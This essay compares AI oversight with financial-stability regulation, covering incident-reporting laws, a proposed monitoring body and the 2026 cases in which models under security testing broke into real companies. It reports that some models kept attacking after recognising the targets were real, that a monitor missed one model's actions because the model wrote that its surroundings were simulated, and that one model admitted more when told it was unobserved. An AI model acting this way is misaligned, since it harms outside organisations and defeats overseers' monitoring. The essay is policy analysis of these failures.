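Two of the six tools that Mehta borrows have a weak record in the United States. The Federal Reserve never used its countercyclical buffer before the pandemic, and none of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's designations of non-banks lasted beyond 2018. Mehta cites the 2023 and 2026 changes to the designation rules as a sign that such powers depend on politics, but the proposal still relies on a similar designation for AI developers.

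The other four tools are risk-weighted capital, public disclosure, plans for closing a failing firm, and technical experts inside the regulator. Capital rules have the best record of these, but they depend on accounts that an auditor can check.

### Where the comparison with banking breaks down

The lack of such accounts is the first of four differences Mehta lists. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its shareholders' money, so an auditor can check one side against the other, but there is no equivalent check for AI capability. Mehta adds that it took decades of regulatory reporting before anyone could measure the links between banks, and that the same measurements do not exist yet for AI.

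The second difference is that no market continuously prices an AI developer's risk. This may matter less than it seems, because markets and analysts gave little warning of the 2008 crisis or of Silicon Valley Bank's failure.

The third is speed. A credit boom takes years, whereas AI capabilities can change within weeks or months, so officials would have less time to think. Mehta would therefore measure trends over weeks or quarters and tighten the controls immediately after a dangerous test result.

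Finally, AI has no equivalent of a central bank. This is probably the most serious difference, because central banks limited the damage when financial monitoring failed. A developer can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers, which would help with the hiring software, but nobody can recall every copy of a model that someone has stolen or published.

Mehta anticipates the objection that the metrics are estimates built on other estimates and could make a risky system look safe. Mehta replies that they are a first attempt at measurement, which the pilot would improve or disprove. That is reasonable for a pilot, but also a reason not to base binding limits on ECAR yet. In the meantime, the clearing house could do useful work that doesn't require ECAR, such as identifying when the same jailbreak works on two developers' models.

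### A global board and an industry regulator

In September 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, backed the idea of an international body for "technology stability", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. The Canadian Press (*Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, then discussed the idea with other G7 governments. Karadeglija (*AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026) reports that Solomon was still calling for it on 3 December.

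Solomon said the board would evaluate AI models before their release. That is closer to examining individual banks than to the work of the Financial Stability Board, which studies weaknesses across the financial system. A board that tested one model at a time would not find harms that appear only when many products are in use. If it also had the Financial Stability Board's legal status, it could not compel anyone to act on its findings.

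In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, explain that he modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. They cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement.

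### What firms have to report

Some reporting is already compulsory, mostly in the European Union and a few American states. This was the position in December 2026, along with the main voluntary sources:

| Arrangement | Who reports | What | How fast | Does anyone combine reports across firms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Deaths, other serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for deaths, 15 otherwise | No duty to do so, but the EU's AI Office receives some of the reports |
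| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office receives all of them |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | A new state office will publish yearly reports |
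| Illinois, SB 315 | Independent auditors of large frontier developers | Audit findings | Yearly from 2028 | Each audit covers one developer |
| Government AI institutes | The institutes' own staff | Tests of dangerous capabilities | No fixed schedule | They can compare the models they test |
| Public incident databases | Journalists and the public | Alleged harms and, in some databases, near misses | No deadline | Yes, but only for public cases |
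| Developers' usage studies | The developer | How people use its products | When it chooses | No |

The European deadlines for high-risk systems and the Californian deadlines come from *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that Article 55 does not set a number of days. The New York deadline comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois audits come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), which says that no other state yet requires them.

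Mengesha and colleagues criticised how reports in Europe go to different authorities with no duty to combine or publish them. The EU has since centralised some supervision through amendments to the AI Act, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The AI Office now supervises products that a company builds on its own model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The hiring software in the earlier example would mostly remain with national authorities because independent vendors had built it on someone else's model, so five vendors could report the same fault to five different countries.

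Few such reports are likely soon. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The AI Office is still the closest thing to a system-wide monitor. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests three weeks later. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the European Commission, of which the Office is part, has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, what they changed afterwards, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. With both companies' answers, officials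 could look for common causes. But Uuk also describes an open letter warning that the most demanding rules rely on what developers declare about themselves, and calling for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

The laws mostly cover harm that has already happened. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that a developer may see a model help someone with a weapon but never learn whether the person used it. Under California's law, even the theft of a model counts only if it leads to injury, death or, by this account, property damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk, which counts even if nobody is hurt. New York uses California's definition.

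OpenAI told the AI Office about a July 2026 incident in which its models broke out of a test and into another company's systems. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that the law covered this incident but may not cover similar ones.

Neither approach works well for harms that add up slowly. California treats harm as catastrophic only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so 200 extra deaths spread across 200 chatbots would not qualify. The EU's definition includes deaths that an AI system causes indirectly, but somebody has to connect each death to the chatbot, and in the earlier example no firm could tell which deaths were the extra ones.

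Mengesha and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside Europe and the United States that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. The study of twenty jurisdictions covered recommendations as well as requirements, and recorded 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents and 78 cases where a search found none.

### Institutes, databases and usage studies

Government institutes such as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute test models from several developers, so they could notice a weakness that those models share. But they mainly look for dangerous capabilities, and CAISI concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks. A test before release also can't show what happens when millions of people use a product.

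Public incident databases cover a wider range of harms. The best known are the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from the public, and a monitor that searches the news, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Mengesha and colleagues warn that these databases miss most harms and favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. A rising count can mean that AI has become more harmful, more people are using it, or journalists are paying more attention.

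The researchers separate these by estimating the amount of harm and the amount of use, then comparing how fast each is growing. They tried this with conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. An AI model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024, which described two cases. It found twelve for 2025 and estimated that they described about 10,000 to 110,000 cases. Six of the twelve were about individuals, and much of the total probably comes from a few that covered large groups of users. The jump is therefore weak evidence about whether chatbots had become more dangerous.

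The developers have the missing figures on use. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not show how many of them the chatbot harmed or helped, but outsiders could not have calculated it without OpenAI's data.

Developers also publish broader studies of how people use their products. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used AI to classify a large sample of messages and found that more than 70% were unrelated to work. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system that groups similar conversations so that staff can see patterns without reading each one. The system uncovered a network of accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines, a violation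 visible only in the pattern across the accounts. A monitor could use this method across several companies, but each developer now applies it only to its own users and chooses what to publish.

Automated monitoring also misses many incidents inside a single company. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also point out that AI, unlike established high-risk industries, has no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses. Such a system could reveal a shared fault before it causes harm.

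### Bills before the US Congress

In early December 2026 Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

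The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Mehta's proposal, because it would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Evaluators who worked inside several companies could notice problems the companies share, if the regulator let them compare what they found. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

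## Whether an AI monitor would miss risks in the same ways

The four financial episodes went wrong in four different ways, and each has a possible counterpart in AI. Some have already occurred on a small scale, in security tests that went wrong in 2026, while others are still conjecture.

| Kind of failure | In finance | Counterpart in AI | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information split across firms | Each of Archegos's banks saw only its own swaps | Several developers have the same fault, or one firm sees the damage while another holds the logs that explain it | Yes, in the 2026 tests |
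| Many actors reacting alike | Investors sold Treasuries in March 2020, and LDI funds sold gilts in 2022 | Many AI agents make the same mistake at once, or set one another off | Models have made the same mistake, but a chain reaction is conjecture |
| A known weakness tested too mildly | The Bank of England's 2018 test left out repo | A developer knows of a bad tendency but never tests the conditions that bring out its worst form | Yes, at Anthropic |
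| Known problems left without action | Supervisors did not enforce a liquidity rule that Silicon Valley Bank was breaking | A developer or regulator knows of a dangerous flaw and lets the model keep running | Conjecture, as the 2026 tests include no clear case |

### How one accident exposed the others

Before releasing a model, developers often have it attempt simulated break-ins to measure how much it could help a real attacker. The security company Irregular ran such tests for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. According to Anthropic's instructions, the model had no internet access, but the test machines were online, and several models entered the systems of real companies.

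In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, found an AI agent inside its systems, and on 16 July it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach, also on 16 July, unaware that its own models had caused it. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel access credentials it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

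Hugging Face could see the damage from the break-in but not its source. OpenAI had evidence that its models had misbehaved but did not connect that evidence with the break-in. Tom's Hardware cites a Wall Street Journal report that the models were active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI naming its own models as the source on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic began on 23 July, stopped all its security evaluations the same day, and by 24 July had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations whose systems its models had entered. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the activity.

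Irregular reviewed its logs and found that the problem involved other customers too. It told the developers concerned in late July, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

| Incident | Who found it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, in mid-July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic, three incidents | Anthropic, on 23–24 July | 30 July |
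| Meta | Irregular, which told developers in late July | 5 August |
| Google, three incidents in May | Irregular, which told developers in late July | 18 September |
| Anthropic, one incident in January | Anthropic, in August | September |

OpenAI's models also reached outside organisations during Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that the agent in the Hugging Face case got out of a closed test by itself, whereas configuration errors at Anthropic and Meta had left the connection open.

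News of the break-in at Hugging Face led others to look, and within about two weeks they had found incidents at three other developers. But this depended on Hugging Face noticing the intruder and on OpenAI publishing what it found. Anthropic had had evidence of its oldest incident in its files since January.

A clearing house that only collected reports would have received none about these incidents before July, because nobody had noticed them. It could have helped more once the first report arrived, for example by asking every developer on 16 July to check its logs for contact with Hugging Face.

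A system-wide monitor could also have identified the common supplier sooner. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that the public heard about a series of separate breakouts when much of the trouble came from one contractor. Google disclosed its incidents only after the Wall Street Journal reported them. It had felt public disclosure was unnecessary, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google had notified the affected companies and says its model did no damage, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026).

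The companies do not entirely agree on what the common fault was. Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes Meta blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to one test scenario, in which a fictional company's name happened to match a real web address. But Anthropic's three July incidents came from three different scenarios. All three involved an open internet connection, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

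An inspector who visited only one of the two companies might have missed this fault, because the danger came from combining an open internet connection with Anthropic's instruction that there was no internet. Irregular says that realistic tests sometimes need internet access, so the connection alone would not necessarily have looked wrong. The instruction alone would not necessarily have looked wrong either, since it is accurate in a closed test.

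### A known tendency and a missing test

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. In September, it published a longer assessment and said its claims about what the models believed had been too strong. The models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly. A monitor that relied on the July account would have classified the incidents as configuration errors and recommended better isolation, which would have addressed only part of the problem.

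Anthropic had described milder forms of both tendencies in the reports it publishes with new models, but its tests before release did not show that they could be this severe. It had never run a security exercise where there were mixed signs about whether the target was real and no permitted system contained the solution. The Bank of England made a similar mistake in 2018, when it knew about pension funds' repo borrowing but tested only their derivatives.

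Once Anthropic built such an exercise, the worst-behaved model, Claude Mythos 5, took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The right test would probably have revealed the danger, but Anthropic designed this one after it knew what had gone wrong. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was a simulation. That was true in this exercise, so they may behave differently in real systems.

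### Acting alike and failing to act

The tests are some evidence that models from different developers can make the same mistake. Irregular says that several models targeted the same real website because its name matched the fictional target's. It adds that most leading models would have found the site easy to enter, so the incident reveals little about any one of them. The models differed more in what they did next. Google says its model stopped once it recognised that the targets were real, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and continued.

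AI agents can also influence one another. Fortune (2026) reports that before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models had used an internal message board to help each other with tasks, without the company's knowledge. But neither case resembled a fire sale, and a chain reaction among agents owned by many firms is still conjecture.

These incidents also include no clear counterpart to Silicon Valley Bank. Anthropic stopped its tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, and Irregular disabled the scenario. Google delayed telling the public, but there is no sign that it left the fault in place. This is weak reassurance, because correcting a flaw in a product with paying customers could cost a developer far more than switching off a test. At Credit Suisse, the fear of losing a client delayed action for months. Regulators have also had little time to fail, since the European Union's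 AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026.

### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Using the same model in many places does not spread risk the way using many unrelated models would. The variance of the failure rate measures the difference.

Suppose there are *n* deployments of AI, and each either fails or works in a given month. Let *σ*² be the variance of one deployment's outcome, and *ρ* the correlation between any two. The variance of the total number of failures has *n* terms of *σ*², one for each deployment, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *ρσ*², for the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

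*σ*²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

The second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the first does not. With 1,000 deployments and *ρ* = 0.1, the brackets come to 0.1009, compared with 0.001 if failures are independent. The variance is therefore about 100 times as large, and the standard deviation about ten times as large. Adding another million deployments would barely reduce either.

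If each deployment has a 1% chance of failing, the expected number of failures among 1,000 is ten, whatever the correlation. What changes is how far the number typically strays from ten:

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the number of failures | Number of independent deployments with the same spread in their failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 2 |

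The number of failures can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 32 around an average of ten means many ordinary months and a few terrible ones. For example, the correlation is about 0.1 if about 500 deployments fail in one month out of 250, or once in about 21 years, and roughly eight fail in each of the other months. Somebody who kept perfect records for ten years would more likely than not see only ordinary months and estimate the risk at eight failures in 1,000.

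The 0.1 figure is only an illustration, and the real correlation could differ greatly between uses. A shared fault does not always make everything fail at once. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, so the open connection was present in many runs in which nothing went wrong. A model that wrongly rejects the same job applicants every time it sees them would produce much more closely correlated failures.

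### Nagaraj and Lee's case for prevention

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (August 2026), Nagaraj and Lee base a theory of system-wide risk on this kind of dependence. They conclude that only prevention, not monitoring, can remove the risk from a shared model. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the paper gives only their own views.

They start with the formula that banks use for expected losses on a loan, which multiplies the chance of default, the share of the loan lost in a default, and the amount owed. For an AI agent (a system that takes actions instead of only giving answers), the equivalent is

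expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of making a mistake that costs 500 customers $2,000 each. Its expected harm is $100 a day. For 1,000 such agents, the expected harm is $100,000 a day, whether or not they fail together. But if they fail independently, the daily loss is usually zero and occasionally $1 million. If they always fail together, they lose $1 billion in a single day once every 27 years on average, and nothing on other days. Nagaraj and Lee measure risk by the average loss in the worst cases. They show that when agents share a model, this average loss per agent cannot fall below a certain level, however many agents there are.

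Separating agents from one another can stop a fault from spreading between them, but it does not help if they all had the fault from the start. The paper also considers agents that base their actions on what other agents do. If they do this more under stress, they can start to fail together even without a shared fault, much as funds with different investments all sold Treasuries in March 2020.

The argument against monitoring rests on two assumptions about irreversible harm. The first, which Nagaraj and Lee label A3, is that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. They use it to prove that no amount of detection can substitute for prevention. The second, which they call commit-exogeneity, is in effect that controls operating while the agents run do not affect the rate of irreversible accidents.

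In the simplest version, such accidents arrive at a constant rate of *h* a year. The chance of at least one in *T* years is then

1 − e^(−*hT*)

If *h* is 2% a year, the chance of at least one accident over ten years is 18%. A monitor that detects every accident the moment it happens leaves this chance unchanged. Halving *h*, for example by removing the agents' ability to take the dangerous action, lowers the chance to 9.5%.

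The theory largely assumes its conclusion, since it defines review as coming too late and then concludes that better review does not help. It is still useful for identifying what to check in a particular case, namely whether the harm is irreversible and whether anyone can stop the action before it takes effect.

### When review can come in time

Many AI failures are at least partly reversible. An employer who learns that its software has wrongly rejected applicants can reconsider them, and a software company can undo a bad update. In such cases, quick detection reduces the harm even if it does not prevent the first mistake. The assumptions fit better when an agent publishes private records or controls machinery that can injure someone within seconds.

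In Anthropic's 2026 incidents the harm was partly irreversible, because the models obtained other companies' data and credentials. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, which left plenty of time to intervene, but nobody was reviewing the runs closely enough to catch the behaviour. Anthropic later tested its monitors on the incidents and found that new ones, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught it, so the assumption that review cannot intercept the action did not hold here.

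The disagreement may be partly about what counts as prevention. Under Nagaraj and Lee's definition, a monitor that holds back an action until it passes a check could count, but one that reads the logs afterward could not. A system-wide body would mostly read logs afterward, as the AI Office and the proposed clearing house would, so Nagaraj and Lee's argument applies more strongly to such a body than to a developer's own controls.

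Monitors can also share faults. Another of Anthropic's monitors, which looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness in the reasoning a model writes down, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to rule out real harm. If many firms used the same monitor, adding more copies of it would not help. Nagaraj and Lee find a similar limit to detection, which adding more observers does not remove.

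Nagaraj and Lee's theory leaves more room for a system-wide monitor than its conclusion suggests. Detection cannot undo the first accident, but it can lead to changes that make the next one less likely. In July 2026, after a few incidents were discovered, Anthropic and Irregular searched their records and closed off the cause. Nagaraj and Lee's remedy is to limit how much of the system depends on any one model. That requires someone to know which firms use which models, including firms that buy a product without knowing what it runs on.

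Spreading deployments across models can also increase ordinary failures. Suppose that in an ordinary month the best model fails in 1% of deployments and each of its four rivals fails in 3%. If 1,000 deployments all use the best model, about ten fail, but a shared fault could affect all 1,000. If the deployments are split evenly among the five models, about 26 fail, but a fault in one model affects at most 200. Spreading deployments helps even less if different developers' models make the same mistakes, as several did in Irregular's tests.

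Nagaraj and Lee argue that each firm spends too little on prevention because much of the benefit goes to others, and that the shortfall grows with the firm's reach. They add that a widely used model is a more attractive target, since an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit it wherever the model is used. These are good arguments for some form of regulation, but they don't establish how strict it should be. The numbers in the paper are illustrative, and they call fitting the theory to real data the central open problem.

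### Better records than in finance

AI developers have much more detailed records than financial supervisors had in any of the four episodes. For example, after finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

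Developers can also repeat events under different conditions. Anthropic restarted its models from points in the middle of the incidents, changed the evidence they saw, and found that Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Nobody could rerun March 2021 with a higher margin requirement to see whether Archegos would have behaved differently.

These records have limits. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, including those of the January incident. The four incidents involved seven runs, or only about one run for every 1.3 million transcripts left to review after the first pass of the larger search. Irregular explains that security tests are especially hard to search because a model doing what the test asks already looks like an attacker.

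A model's own statements can also mislead. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. A record of what an agent did is better evidence than its explanation, as it was with Archegos, whose lies to its lenders did not affect the trades that the banks had reported.

An outside monitor would also need permission to see the logs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating Anthropic's incidents under an agreement that gives it wide access for an initial eight weeks. The agreement is with only one developer, which could have refused it. Irregular wants companies to agree, before the next incident, on rules for sharing transcripts.

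### Faster withdrawal, but no central bank

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, and can stop a test even more easily. Financial supervisors seldom had an option that easy. For example, ordering Silicon Valley Bank to sell its bonds in late 2022 might have started the run that the order was meant to prevent.

Withdrawing a model would be harder if thousands of businesses depended on it. They might all switch to the same few rival providers on the same day, and those providers might not have enough computing capacity, just as dealers ran out of capacity to take on more Treasuries in March 2020. Nothing like this happened in the 2026 incidents, but a system-wide exercise could ask firms which provider they would switch to.

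Once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't withdraw every copy or see how people use them. But released weights can also help defenders. According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face ended the attack with help from a Chinese model with released weights.

Even if AI had an equivalent of a central bank, cash would do less good than it did in 2020 and 2022. People harmed by a faulty model would need other things, such as restored files, a second look at a job application or medical treatment. Money could compensate some of these people, but it would not stop the harm from spreading or make leaked data private again.

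Assessments of AI models can go out of date within months, because newer models can differ in behavior as well as capability. Anthropic's January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By September the company was comparing its later Mythos 5 with two still newer models, which took harmful actions much less often. A yearly survey of AI models would mostly describe models that developers had already replaced.
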